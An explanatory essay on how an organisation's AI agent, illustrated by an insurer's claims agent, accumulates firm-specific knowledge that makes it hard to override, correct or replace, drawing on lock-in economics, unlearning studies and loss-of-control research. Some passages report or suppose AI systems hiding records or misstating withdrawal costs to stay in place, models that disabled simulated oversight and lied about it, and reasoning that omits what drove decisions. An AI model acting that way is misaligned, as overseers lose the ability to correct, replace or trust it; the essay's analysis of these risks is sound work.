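# Whether an AI system that knows an organisation in depth can become hard to reverse or override

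## What it means to reverse or override an AI system

Organisations give AI systems work that depends on knowing how the organisation runs, such as which supplier gets paid early and which complaints go straight to the lawyers. A system that does such work for years builds up this knowledge, partly in stored notes and partly in behaviour that developers or users have tuned. Can the people in charge still correct such a system, replace it or switch it off, and if not, what stops them? Few studies have addressed these questions directly. Most of the evidence comes from related fields, such as the economics of switching suppliers and research on people who work alongside automated machinery, and it must be applied to AI systems with some care.

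### An insurer and its claims agent

Suppose that an insurer put an AI agent in charge of household claims three years ago. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. This one reads each claim, looks up the policy, writes to the customer for missing papers and checks the repairer's estimate. Then it pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to a person. It also keeps notes, which now cover several hundred exceptions. Claims from one river valley wait for a second survey, because damage there tends to show up months late. One roofing firm invoices in two parts, so its second invoice is not a duplicate. Some customers of a company that the insurer bought decades ago keep a benefit that the current policy wording doesn't mention. The clerk who agreed to this has retired, and no employee remembers the agreement.

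Customers now complain that the agent refuses too many small water-damage claims, and the managers agree and want to change how it decides. They can rewrite its instructions this afternoon, but nobody can tell them which refusals come from a pointless habit and which come from an exception that once had a good reason. If they loosen the rule across the board, they may pay out on the fraud that one of those notes was meant to catch. To review the exceptions one at a time, they need somebody who can judge them.

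The insurer's exceptions are firm-specific knowledge, which is knowledge of one organisation's people, procedures, exceptions and history that has little value elsewhere. Much of this knowledge is also tacit, meaning people use it in their work but have not written it down and often could not fully state it. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) describes the trouble AI agents have in software development when they lack firm-specific knowledge. General training does not teach them a company's own naming conventions, deployment constraints or compliance requirements, so senior engineers have to specify these manually.

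An agent that keeps notes can fill some of that gap. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) reports a test in which agents worked through a series of tasks on three business-software platforms. Some could save notes on workflows and troubleshooting, while others started fresh every time. The agents that kept notes succeeded more often on all three platforms. The gain was only 1.6 percentage points on GitLab, which has a well-documented interface that the underlying model's training already covered. On ServiceNow it was 3.4 points, and the average cost per task fell by 43.7%. The gain was largest on ERPNext, a less common platform. These were test tasks, not three years of work in a claims department. Still, if notes help most where general training helps least, they seem very well suited to an insurer's private exceptions, and the managers had sensible reasons to let the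 agent accumulate so many.

### Formal control and effective control

The insurer is the agent's principal, the person or body that the AI system acts for and that has the right to direct it. Overriding the agent means setting aside a particular decision or action while the system stays in use, as when a manager pays a claim that the agent refused. Reversal means withdrawing the system, replacing it, or returning both it and the organisation's procedures to an earlier state. An engineer may be able to restore an old version of the agent within the hour, but that doesn't bring back the people who used to do the work around it.

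*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act lists both sorts of ability for the people who oversee a high-risk AI system. They must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Reversing one output leaves the system in place, so it is a kind of override. EIOPA (2025), the EU's insurance authority, gave insurers similar guidance in an opinion on AI governance that covers human oversight and record-keeping.

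Formal control is the legal right and technical means to override or withdraw the system. Effective control is the ability to use formal control in time, with enough knowledge, and without more expense or disruption than the organisation can bear. An organisation can keep full formal control while losing almost all effective control.

An organisation can keep the formal right to override or switch off an AI agent while losing much of its practical ability to do so. Suppose an insurer uses an agent to decide claims. In the first year, twenty claims handlers work beside it. A manager who doubts a refusal can ask one of them, get an answer in ten minutes and override the agent if necessary. If the agent failed altogether, the department would work overtime for a few weeks. By the third year, four handlers remain, and they mostly answer the phone. A manager who opens a refused claim finds a reason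 that refers to an exception she can't check. Sixty more files are waiting, so she lets the refusal stand. If she switched the agent off, four people would have to handle thousands of claims. Yet the contract hasn't changed. The insurer can still cancel at a month's notice and the administrators still have their passwords, so an auditor who checked only those things would find nothing wrong.

The gap between the right to override and the ability to do so is much older than AI. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) recounts that the sociologist Max Weber distinguished the formal right to issue a command from the probability that anyone will obey it. Economists draw a related distinction between formal and real authority, and *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies it to AI systems that choose which options managers see. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 of the EU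 AI Act as requiring a person who is able to override the system, not merely one who is present. The same paper reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class if the reviewer cannot in fact overturn the output.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight and matches them to Article 14, and *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) restates them in plain terms. The overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce a risk, control of her own conduct (she is not exhausted or drunk), and the motivation to do the job properly. The insurer's manager has the means and, we assume, the motivation, but she lacks the knowledge. The conditions suit a single override well but reversal less well, because a manager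 who met all four could still have nobody to give the claims to.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) address that second difficulty in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. The paper is a conceptual analysis of how AI might contribute to human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or permanent disempowerment, and it contains no measurements. They accept that people can often switch a computer off, but argue that when important work relies on an AI process, stopping the process disrupts the work, which creates strong pressure to keep it running. An organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access and still find it harder and harder to intervene, because it has no workable alternative. This difficulty can grow as the organisation delegates more, because its people may lose the knowledge and resources they would need to take the work back. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore focus on whether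 delegation remains "reversible in practice", since an organisation may have a nominal right to withdraw it but be unable to do so.

They add that an organisation can avoid this situation. Stopping the system is less disruptive if there is a separate fallback, if some staff still know how to do the work, and if someone has already tested the changeover. The insurer, for example, could have kept eight handlers instead of four.

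Their examples are finance, medicine, logistics and other functions on which whole societies rely. Nothing in the reasoning depends on that scale, though, and it seems to survive the move to one company. (What happens when whole societies lose the ability to take decisions back, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment, is a much larger claim.) The paper also lists six factors that shape the capacity to intervene, written as

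C_int = f(L_loc, O_obs, A_auth, I_iso, D_dep, B_red)

The paper gives no form for the function f and no scale for its inputs, so nobody can calculate a score from it. The function works quite well as a checklist when applied to the insurer after three years.

| Factor in Sienicki and Sienicki | The insurer in year three |
| --- | --- |
| L_loc: ability to locate the process that causes the trouble | Partial: the refusals are visible, the exceptions behind them are hard to trace |
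| O_obs: how far people can observe its behaviour | Good for payments and refusals, poor for reasons |
| A_auth: authority to intervene | Complete |
| I_iso: ability to isolate or interrupt the components | Complete |
| D_dep: dependence of important functions on the system | Very high |
| B_red: independent fallback capacity | Four people |

Two of the six rows cover formal control. The word "independent" in the last row also matters, because a second copy of the same agent, with the same notes, would keep processing claims if a server broke down but would not help managers who had stopped trusting the notes.

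### Three kinds of dependence

People who worry about being stuck with an AI system often run together three situations that have different causes and different cures.

Supplier dependence is reliance on the company that provides the system. The supplier can raise its prices, change its terms or go out of business, and the customer has to put up with it. This dependence also arises with software that doesn't use AI, such as accounting packages, which can be hard to leave.

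System dependence is reliance on a particular system and everything it has accumulated, regardless of who runs it. If the supplier gave the insurer the whole agent, including its code and notes, permanently and for free, that would end supplier dependence. But the managers still couldn't replace the agent with another one, or with people, without losing the use of several hundred exceptions.

Both situations produce switching costs, which are everything an organisation loses or pays by moving from one system to another or back to human work. Lock-in, which economists have modelled formally, occurs when switching costs keep an organisation with a system it would not choose afresh. An insurer that would choose its AI agent again because the agent handles claims well is not locked in, however high its switching costs.

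Sources disagree about how high the switching costs of AI agents will be. According to *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026), the memory of current agents is not portable, so engineers who move an agent to another framework must rewrite its memory logic or translate a disorganised mix of files and prompts. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) expects much of that labour to become cheap, because AI agents can map the data and test the new connections themselves. On this theory, lock-in disappears where it came only from the work of migration, but remains where context cannot be exported or other parties refuse to move. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, since the first describes present software and the second makes a prediction. For the insurer, much depends on whether the notes make sense outside the agent that wrote them. If they are plain text that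 a person can read, the company may even be better off than it was with the retired clerk, who left no notes.

In the third situation, the system itself acts to stay in place. It might hide records that a successor would need, or give managers a false account of what withdrawal would cost. Supplier dependence and system dependence would arise even with a perfectly obedient agent, but this situation requires an AI with goals of its own. Having "goals" here can mean only that the system's behaviour steers towards some result that the principal did not ask for, or that conflicts with its instructions. The system needn't value its own survival. Sienicki and Sienicki note that continued operation can be useful to a system as a step towards some other objective, though they add that not every capable AI must therefore resist intervention.

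*The Authority Resolution Framework* holds that an AI agent has no independent interest in consolidating authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes the more cautious and defensible claim that most present-day agents "arguably" have no hidden agenda, though they can still go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on the risks of general-purpose AI, describes laboratory experiments in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. These results count against the *Framework*'s unqualified claim, but they are not evidence that a claims agent would do the same unprompted, because the experimenters supplied both the goal and the pressure.

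Research on AI risk has mostly looked at this last possibility, under the name "loss of control". The 2025 edition of the same review, the *International AI Safety Report*, separates active loss of control, in which systems behave in ways that undermine human control, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. It notes that unintended active scenarios have had the most attention from researchers. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) draws a similar distinction between losing control *of* an AI that gets round its safeguards and losing control *to* an AI by gradually ceding it, as in the insurer's case on a small scale.

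Even the literature on losing control of AI offers rather little on the ordinary organisation that has every right to withdraw a system but can't afford to, because most of its definitions cover only larger problems. The 2026 review limits "loss of control" to scenarios in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible", and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its taxonomy on the difference between those two. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) places events on two axes, severity and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). Its threshold for serious cases is damage on a national scale, so an insurer that could not get rid of its agent would probably count as a "deviation", the lowest of three grades, even if it stayed stuck for years. The playbook also excludes human disempowerment.

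### What would count as evidence

Testing whether an organisation has effective control over its AI system requires measuring what happens when people use that control. A cancellation clause shows only formal control, and a working stop button shows little more. The fact that an organisation has never withdrawn its system doesn't prove much either, since the organisation may simply be content with it. Four quantities would be informative.

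One measure is the time it takes to withdraw the system, counted from the managers' decision until the work is running acceptably without it. The insurer can switch off the agent within a minute, but its claims handling may take months to recover. Another measure is lost output, which for the insurer means how far the number of claims settled each week falls below the previous level, and for how long. Failure to recover by a given date shows only that recovery hasn't happened yet. Sienicki and Sienicki make this point about collapsed civilisations, and it applies equally to a claims department, where calling the loss permanent would require a separate argument for why recovery would remain out of reach.

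Errors made after the agent is withdrawn are harder to count. The insurer would first need to know the agent's own error rate, or it will blame the new arrangement for mistakes that the agent also made. The worst errors may also go unrecorded. If nobody remembers the old benefit, staff who refuse it won't record a mistake, and the error will stay out of the count until a customer finds the letter from decades ago.

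The remaining quantity is the number of overrides that should have happened but did not. A low override rate can't show this, because the rate is low both when the agent is right and when the managers have given up. Measuring it requires someone who independently knows the correct answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the wrong ones when correction took extra effort, or when they held more favourable attitudes towards AI. Their task was simpler than that of managers overseeing an agent with three years' head start, but the method would transfer. The insurer could mix in claims for which an outside expert had already determined the right outcome, and count how many of the agent's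 mistakes the managers failed to correct. The report also mentions "reliance drills", a proposal for monitoring over-reliance on AI systems.

Such a count must include mistaken overrides as well as missed ones. A manager who paid every claim the agent refused would never miss a needed override, but she would also pay the fraudulent claims. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats deciding whether to override as part of detecting errors, and includes the risks that human intervention introduces among those oversight should reduce.

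## How an AI system comes to hold an organisation's knowledge

The insurer's claims agent draws its knowledge from several stores. Different people and programs have filled them at different times, and some are much easier to correct than others. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (2026), a case study of one researcher's working set-up, describes users who embed agents in an environment of memory, files, scripts, calendars and workflows, and the claims agent works in a similar one.

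### Where the knowledge lies

The insurer's agent can search policy wordings, letters and closed claims. Most systems like it use retrieval. Software splits each document into passages and computes an embedding for each, a long list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It stores the embeddings in a vector index. When a claim arrives, the software computes the claim's embedding, finds the passages with the closest embeddings, and gives the model their text. The model itself doesn't change, so staff can correct an answer by correcting the document and updating the index.

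Saved memories are notes that the agent writes as it works, and instructions are text that engineers or managers write for it. Engineers fine-tune a model by training it further on examples, here closed claims. This adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that its decisions move closer to those in the examples. Two other stores of knowledge are easy to overlook. Engineers keep evaluation records, which contain test cases, the expected answers and the scores of past versions. An agent that can program will also have written scripts and procedures that keep running even if nobody remembers them.

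A typical arrangement looks like this, though products differ.

| Store | How it fills | Reading and correcting | Exporting and deleting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents and their index | Staff file documents, software indexes them | Easy for documents; the index needs an update | Documents move easily; another embedding model needs a new index |
| Saved memories | The agent writes notes during its work | Easy if the product shows the notes | Depends on the product; summaries may repeat a deleted note |
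| Instructions and workflow files | Engineers, managers and sometimes the agent write them | Easy | Easy, but another model may interpret them differently |
| Fine-tuned weights | A training run on past cases | Nobody can read them; correction takes more training | Export only if the supplier allows it; no way to delete a single fact |
| Evaluation records | Engineers collect cases, software logs scores | Easy | Cases move easily; old scores describe the old model |
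| Code and procedures | The agent or an engineer writes them | Possible for someone who reads code | Easy to copy; deletion may break other steps |

### One correction, followed through the stores

Suppose the roofing firm that used to invoice in two parts has changed its accounting software and sends one invoice per job. A second invoice is now a duplicate, and the insurer has just paid twice for the same roof. A claims manager deletes the line about the firm from the agent's notes. She also tells the agent about the change, and it replies that it has updated its records.

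The firm's old letter explaining its two-part invoices is still in the document store. The next time a second invoice arrives, the search may well retrieve that letter because it closely matches the question, and the agent may rely on it and pay. If the manager deletes the letter too, the index can keep returning passages from it until somebody updates the index. The closed claims are harder to deal with, because the insurer paid a second invoice without query in dozens of them and can't delete them, since it needs them for its accounts.

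The agent has also occasionally condensed its notes. In one summary it wrote that roofers often bill in stages, a guess based on this firm and perhaps one other. The summary doesn't name the firm, so a search for the name won't find it. Long ago, an engineer added the firm's supplier number to a list of exemptions in the workflow file. In its first year, the agent wrote a script that matches invoices to jobs, and the script contains the same exemption. The script runs before the model receives the claim, so nothing the manager tells the agent will affect it.

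The most troublesome trace is in the evaluation records. Two years ago an engineer saved a test case in which the right answer was to pay this firm's second invoice. When the engineers next test the agent, the corrected version will fail that case, which the old version would have passed. Anyone who doesn't know about the roofer's new software will think the correction is a fault and may well restore the old behaviour.

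An AI system can also hold an organisation's knowledge in its weights. If the insurer fine-tuned the model last year on forty thousand closed claims, that training made it slightly more likely to pay second invoices from roofers, and nobody can look up how much more likely.

All of this can happen without a malfunction or a reluctant agent. The manager's deletion worked as designed, but only in the one store where she used it. She would have done better to keep the old note, mark it as out of date with the reason, and then correct every other place the exception had reached. But she could do that only if somebody had recorded where each exception went, which is extra work at the time and only becomes useful years later.

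### Removing a fact from trained weights

People can delete a file because it has an address, and a fact in a trained model has no such address. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, a little after each example or small batch of examples x:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(x, θ_old)

L measures how badly the model predicts the example, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is a small step size. Each step starts from the weights left by the earlier examples, so the effect of one claim depends on the claims before it and changes the effect of those after it. Subtracting that claim's step a year later does not give the model the insurer would have had without the claim.

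The sure way to remove a claim's influence from a model is to retrain the model without that claim. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, reduced the retraining needed by splitting the training data into separate portions, training a model on each and combining their answers, so that a deletion means retraining only one of the models. However, each model then learns from less data. An insurer has an easier option, because fine-tuning often leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The engineers can discard the adapter and train another on a cleaned set of claims. Cleaning the set is difficult, though, because nobody labelled the claims that led the model to treat second invoices as reliable.

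Researchers have also looked for ways to remove information without starting again. A common approach trains the model to do worse on the unwanted material while it keeps its performance on everything else, which means choosing θ to minimise

L_retain(θ) − λ L_forget(θ)

where λ sets how hard the training pushes towards forgetting. Models treated in this way often stop giving the unwanted answer, but that doesn't establish that the information has gone.

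Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning was meant to remove, then asked about other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set. For information from the original training, this restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so most of the knowledge was evidently still there. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, got a similar result without retraining, by rounding the weights to four bits each, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, before the rounding models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and after it they retained 83%.

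These experiments tested language models, not agents at work, and nobody is likely to attack a claims agent to recover a roofer's billing habits. But compression and further tuning are ordinary maintenance, and either could bring back an old habit by accident. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned in later fine-tuning can be removed more thoroughly than facts from the original training, and the insurer's exceptions would be learned in fine-tuning. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, took a model that had been through unlearning, partly scrambled its weights and trained it to imitate the unscrambled version. On synthetic tasks, the result resisted relearning about as well as a model trained from scratch without the data, using 60 to 80% of the computing. This is progress, but the method still requires a training run, which takes much longer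 than deleting a note.

In practice, the insurer would probably add an instruction to override the habit rather than change the weights. This works as long as the instruction stays in place, but it adds another line to the workflow file whose purpose the next engineer will have to guess.

### What products remember

Whether an organisation has to deal with knowledge stored in a model's weights depends on which product it buys. In 2025, OpenAI's help pages for ChatGPT described saved memories, which a user can list and delete, and a separate setting that lets the model draw on past chats. Deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it, so a user who wants to remove something must delete both. OpenAI may keep a log of deleted memories for up to 30 days. The owner of an Enterprise workspace can switch memory off for everyone in it.

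Anthropic added memory to the Team and Enterprise plans of its assistant Claude in September 2025. Claude writes a summary of what it has learned from earlier conversations, and the user can read and edit it. Each project has a separate memory, and an Enterprise administrator can disable the feature. For developers who build their own agents, Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets Claude read and write files in storage the developer runs. An insurer that used this tool could search, copy or delete the files with ordinary software and give them to another system without converting them.

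Both products' memory features add stored text to the model's input and leave its weights unchanged during use. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning, announced in May 2025, does train a model on a customer's own material, but as a separate job that the customer sets up. *Model sovereignty is not about owning the model*, an article from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, says that the major providers do not train on business customers' paid-tier data by default, but warns that terms on data retention and model retirement are still subject to negotiation.

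All this is rather favourable to the managers. Day by day, these memory features build up text that a person can in principle read. An organisation's knowledge gets into a model's weights mainly when the organisation decides to fine-tune, and it can choose not to if it expects to want to reverse the change later.

Readable text is still of little use to people who can't find it. *Owned AI* (Zinner, 2026), a self-published briefing on what organisations keep when a model, supplier or employee leaves, calls an organisation "fragmented" when engineering keeps its prompts in repositories, legal analysis is in private chats and the sales team's AI notes are in the customer database. Nobody in such a company can tell what would disappear if a contract ended. Zinner considers this the usual condition but offers no survey to show it. Kjell Carlsson, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, describes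 something similar in IT Brew's *AI agents are making vendor switching messier*. He says that agents are so cheap to start that people all over an organisation start them, and that IT departments struggle even to list which agents they have and what each one uses.

### What a successor system receives

An organisation may have to move its agent to another model even if it is happy with the current one. Thoughtworks notes that one leading provider will shut down two model families in January 2027. Thoughtworks also found that 78% of companies use two or more model families, though a company that uses different models for different jobs may not have moved any job from one model to another.

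Data Transfer Initiative's *The shifting locus of AI portability* (2026) argues that the agent matters for portability and the model does not. The article is about personal data, but the point also applies to companies. In TechRadar's *Why every enterprise needs an AI model exit strategy*, the founder of Autonomize AI, which sells AI systems to American healthcare companies, estimates that general models can often do the first 70% of a task, such as summarising a clinical record. The rest includes how a particular health plan applies a policy and when staff should escalate a case, and the founder wants companies to keep that part outside the model. The 70% figure is a vendor's rule of thumb, but the examples are very close to the insurer's exceptions.

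Kimberly Bloomston, the product and technology chief of the software company 6sense, told IT Brew that the hardest parts to move are fine-tuned models, embeddings and vector indexes, "prompt scaffolding tuned to one model's quirks", and evaluation history. Her company keeps all of these to a minimum. This is one executive's view, sent by email, but most of it follows from how the stores work. A fine-tuned adapter works only with the model it was trained on. One model can't use another's embeddings, so the new system has to process every document again.

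Prompts also cause trouble when an organisation switches models, even though they are plain text. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, told IT Brew that a customer cannot assume a new model will respond to a prompt in the same way, even when both models come from the same provider. He imagines a pricing agent that lowers a price after the switch and sells 10,000 of an item before anybody notices. He recommends keeping prompts precise and splitting a complicated agent into several simple ones. That would be hard for the insurer, whose agent has had three years of small additions, some of which probably exist only to stop the old model from misreading an earlier line.

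Evaluation history is an odd entry on Bloomston's list, because she also says that 6sense's bank of evaluations turns a change of model "from a leap of faith into a regression test", meaning a check that whatever worked before still works. Thoughtworks also counts evaluations among the assets worth owning. Perhaps the test cases in the record carry over to a new model better than the scores do. A test case consists of a claim and the right decision, so it can be used with any system. Engineers can see from the scores of past versions how the old model tended to fail, but the new one will fail in its own ways. The test cases may be the most valuable thing the insurer can hand over, provided someone has removed the one about the roofer.

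A successor can receive every file and still lack the reasoning behind the work. Zinner gives the example of an invented company whose contract with an AI supplier ends on a Friday. On Monday, its software and policy teams still have all their finished work. The software team can also reconstruct why each line of code is there, because its repository holds the tests and the arguments. The policy team did its reasoning in conversations with the supplier's assistant, so it can no longer explain which sources governed its documents, which suggestions reviewers rejected or who approved the result.

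The same gap would cause the insurer problems with the note that claims from the river valley wait for a second survey. Without the reason, a successor can follow the rule but can't tell when to stop, such as after the council builds a flood barrier. If the record omits the rejected options, the successor may propose a fixed deduction for late damage, which the insurer tried six years ago and dropped after a run of complaints. If nobody recorded the approval, a manager can't tell whether the legal department insisted on the delay or the agent introduced it during a wet autumn, so she leaves it in place. The managers in the last section, who could not tell pointless habits from sensible exceptions, lacked this same information.

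Zinner tests ownership by asking what an organisation can replace "without forgetting how to function". By that standard, a company can own its capability while renting every model it uses, and running everything on its own machines doesn't guarantee ownership. The idea is sensible but has little evidence behind it. Zinner and an AI agent called Beacon Bot published the briefing themselves, drawing on their own exit drills and advertising eighty "successor runs". Readers can't learn anything from that count without knowing which files each successor received, what work it had to continue and who marked that work. Because the same small operation devised and publicised the drills, the number shouldn't persuade anybody until outsiders have repeated them.

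### Whether the agent leaves a better record than the clerk

The agent might still look after the insurer's knowledge better than the people it replaced, because people are often very bad at handing over what they know. The insurer's retired clerk, who left no record of the old customer benefit, was quite normal. TechTarget's *What a leadership transition reveals about your data strategy* puts the average tenure of a chief data officer at two and a half years. Swaroop Jagadish, who runs the data company DataHub, says there that each of these officers has a private understanding of which data to trust and why the company made certain decisions, all of which can be lost when the officer leaves. In IT Brew's *How to hand off an IT project when you’re leaving*, Mike Wehrs of the telecommunications company TieTechnology estimates that files and explanations make up only 20% of what a successor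 needs. He wants the person leaving to pass on the rest, such as the reasoning behind decisions, in what may be only two weeks.

An agent has to write things down just to carry its work from one day to the next. In the same article, Andy Sen of the software company AppDirect recommends feeding every document about a project into an agent, so that whoever takes over can ask it questions. *The enterprise agent portability problem is coming*, an opinion piece by Crimmins published by the privacy association IAPP, argues that agents in long use come to reflect how professionals order their questions and handle doubt. When the workers leave, what he calls an "agentic shadow" of them stays with the employer. Crimmins objects on behalf of the workers, who have to rebuild their methods in their next job. But if he is right about how agents absorb these methods, the employer now retains reasoning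 that it used to lose with each resignation.

Neither Sen nor Crimmins offers measurements. The closest thing to a test is the last section's experiment on business software, in which agents' own notes helped them with later tasks. The experiment does not show whether a claims handler could run a department from such notes.

The evidence on the other side is also thin. Zinner (2026), in *We Went Looking for the Agentic Web*, searched for operations in which an agent held a continuing job, made decisions with consequences and left a record that an outsider could inspect. Only a handful of sites qualified, and most of the operations published no history of their decisions or mistakes, though they may keep private records. A more serious doubt is whether the reasons an agent writes down are its real ones. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*,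 slipped hints into test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only about a quarter of the time. That model is now old, and test questions differ from insurance claims, but the result is a reason not to treat an agent's notes as a full account of why it decided as it did. Managers could be misled by such notes, whereas they know they have no record of the clerk's reasons.

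Wehrs says that in the second week of a human handover, the successor should do the job while the leaver watches and corrects. This check would suit AI agents too. The insurer could give the agent's notes and fifty old claims to a handler who has never worked with it, and see how many she can settle and explain.

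## What it costs to replace a system that knows the organisation

When the insurer chose its claims agent three years ago, four suppliers bid and it would have accepted any of them. None of their products had any information about river valleys or roofing firms. If the managers reopened the contest today, the current supplier would have three years of notes on these subjects and the other three would still have none. Nobody at the insurer decided to give one supplier that advantage, which built up as the agent handled claims.

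### How an open choice becomes a costly one

Economists explain part of this with increasing returns, which arise when an option gets better as more people use it. Brian Arthur introduces the best-known model, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by imagining an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose a side more or less at random. Once one side is far enough ahead in numbers, the other drivers choose it too, even if it isn't the better side.

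The model itself has two new technologies, A and B, and a long line of buyers who choose one at a time. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. For a buyer who naturally prefers B, the payoffs are

from A: a + s·n_A  
from B: b + s·n_B

Here b is larger than a, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier buyers who chose each technology, and s is the benefit that each earlier choice adds. This buyer will nevertheless take A as soon as

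n_A − n_B > (b − a)/s

Suppose some buyers value technology B at 10 more than technology A, and each earlier purchase of a technology adds 0.5 to its value. Once A leads by more than 20 buyers, even people who would have preferred B choose A. Everyone after them does the same and B never recovers, although A may lead only because of the order in which people chose. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concludes that an economy can get stuck this way on a path that may be inefficient and is hard to change with ordinary taxes or subsidies.

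Arthur's model describes a market with many separate buyers, not a single company, but the insurer's claims behave a little like those buyers. Each claim the agent handles may produce a note that helps with the next one, so a manager who considers only who should handle today's claim will pick the agent every time, and a newcomer will never get any practice. Unlike Arthur's buyers, who each look after themselves, the insurer can plan across all its claims and deliberately accept some bad months.

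Those months are expensive because the insurer would have to build up the same knowledge twice. In *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of the economics, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) say a buyer faces a switching cost when it has made an investment specific to its current seller and must duplicate it for a new one. They credit the economist Oliver Williamson with the observation that bidders compete on fairly equal terms before a contract, but the winner has an advantage afterwards because it owns or controls assets specific to the deal. Williamson called this the "fundamental transformation". The insurer's several hundred exceptions are one such asset, since they took three years to collect and would be almost worthless to another insurer.

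A supplier can charge for this advantage. In Farrell and Klemperer's simplest model, two identical suppliers compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second, and changing supplier costs the customer s. In the second period the incumbent can charge just under c₂ + s, because a rival would have to charge at least c₂ and the customer would also have to pay s to switch. Both suppliers anticipate this, so they compete the first-period price down to c₁ − s. Over the two periods the customer pays c₁ + c₂, the same as if switching were free.

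So a customer who faces a steep price rise in year three may already have been compensated by a discount in year one. But Farrell and Klemperer judge that switching costs are more likely to raise prices overall than to lower them. And while the insurer can bargain for an opening discount because it expects prices to rise later, it can hardly bargain for one against harms that nobody has thought of yet.

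Few studies measure switching costs directly, and those that Farrell and Klemperer cite concern older products. One examined purchases of mainframe computers by US federal agencies in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy again from a vendor they already used, even after the researcher allowed for other reasons why that vendor might suit them. Another estimated that changing banks in Norway cost customers about 4% of their loan. We can infer little about AI agents from either study, though the first does concern organisations buying computers.

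Several such forces can work together inside an organisation. In *Organizational Path Dependence*, Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch (2009) describe path dependence, in which an organisation starts with a fairly open choice, takes a step that sets off a self-reinforcing process, and ends up with a pattern it finds very hard to leave. Their first driver is coordination, as when repairers and staff all learn to submit papers in the form the agent expects, and each newcomer finds it easiest to do the same. Another is complementary activities. If the insurer's fraud team has built its checks around the agent's output, replacing the agent means rebuilding the checks. Practice also makes the existing arrangement more efficient, and branch managers go along with it because they expect everyone else to.

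Sydow and colleagues distinguish path dependence from sunk costs. If the insurer has already spent two million euros on its agent, that money is gone whether or not it keeps the agent, and it shouldn't affect the decision. They also see lock-in within organisations as a matter of degree, partly because managers can give orders. But managers can't transfer experience by giving an order. Where practice keeps the old arrangement in place, Sydow and colleagues expect even a better replacement to need quite some time to catch up, and the organisation may have to subsidise the replacement in the meantime.

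This creates a problem of timing that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Collingridge was writing about technologies that affect whole societies, but the dilemma also applies to a claims department. In the agent's third month, the insurer could have replaced it in a fortnight but had no reason to, because nobody had yet complained about water damage claims.

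### A worked example

The managers can put rough numbers on the decision. They should replace the agent only if

H > gT/2 + M + P

H is the harm they expect to avoid by replacing the agent. It covers only harm they can't stop by correcting the agent while still using it, because otherwise a correction would be cheaper. The old agent's knowledge of the firm is worth g euros a month, and a new agent needs T months to catch up. M is the cost of migration, such as moving files and connecting the new agent to the payment system. P is the cost of temporarily running both systems side by side.

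The term gT/2 comes from a triangle. In its first month the newcomer falls short of the old agent by the full g. If it learns at a steady rate, the shortfall shrinks in a straight line and reaches zero after T months, so on average it is g/2. These are imaginary figures for three situations:

| Situation | g per month | T | gT/2 | M | P | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After three years | €100,000 | 12 months | €600,000 | €300,000 | €150,000 | €1,050,000 |
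| After three years, with usable exported records | €100,000 | 3 months | €150,000 | €300,000 | €150,000 | €600,000 |
| After three months | €10,000 | 2 months | €10,000 | €50,000 | €20,000 | €80,000 |

Suppose that the wrongful refusals will cost the insurer €800,000 in compensation, legal fees and lost customers. The managers know about the refusals and would like to stop them. They have the passwords and the right to cancel. And they keep the agent, because leaving would cost €250,000 more than it saved. A firm in this position will rationally tolerate any harm below €1.05 million. With good exported records, the threshold falls to €600,000 and the same managers, facing the same refusals, would replace the agent. (What a supplier can export depends on where the knowledge lies, as the last section described.)

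The bottom row is Collingridge's dilemma in euros. After three months, €80,000 of expected harm would have been enough to justify leaving.

The threshold is a total, so the monthly harm the insurer will tolerate depends on how long it would otherwise keep the agent. Over another three years, €1.05 million comes to about €29,000 a month. If the insurer plans to replace all its software in a year anyway, the figure is €87,500 a month.

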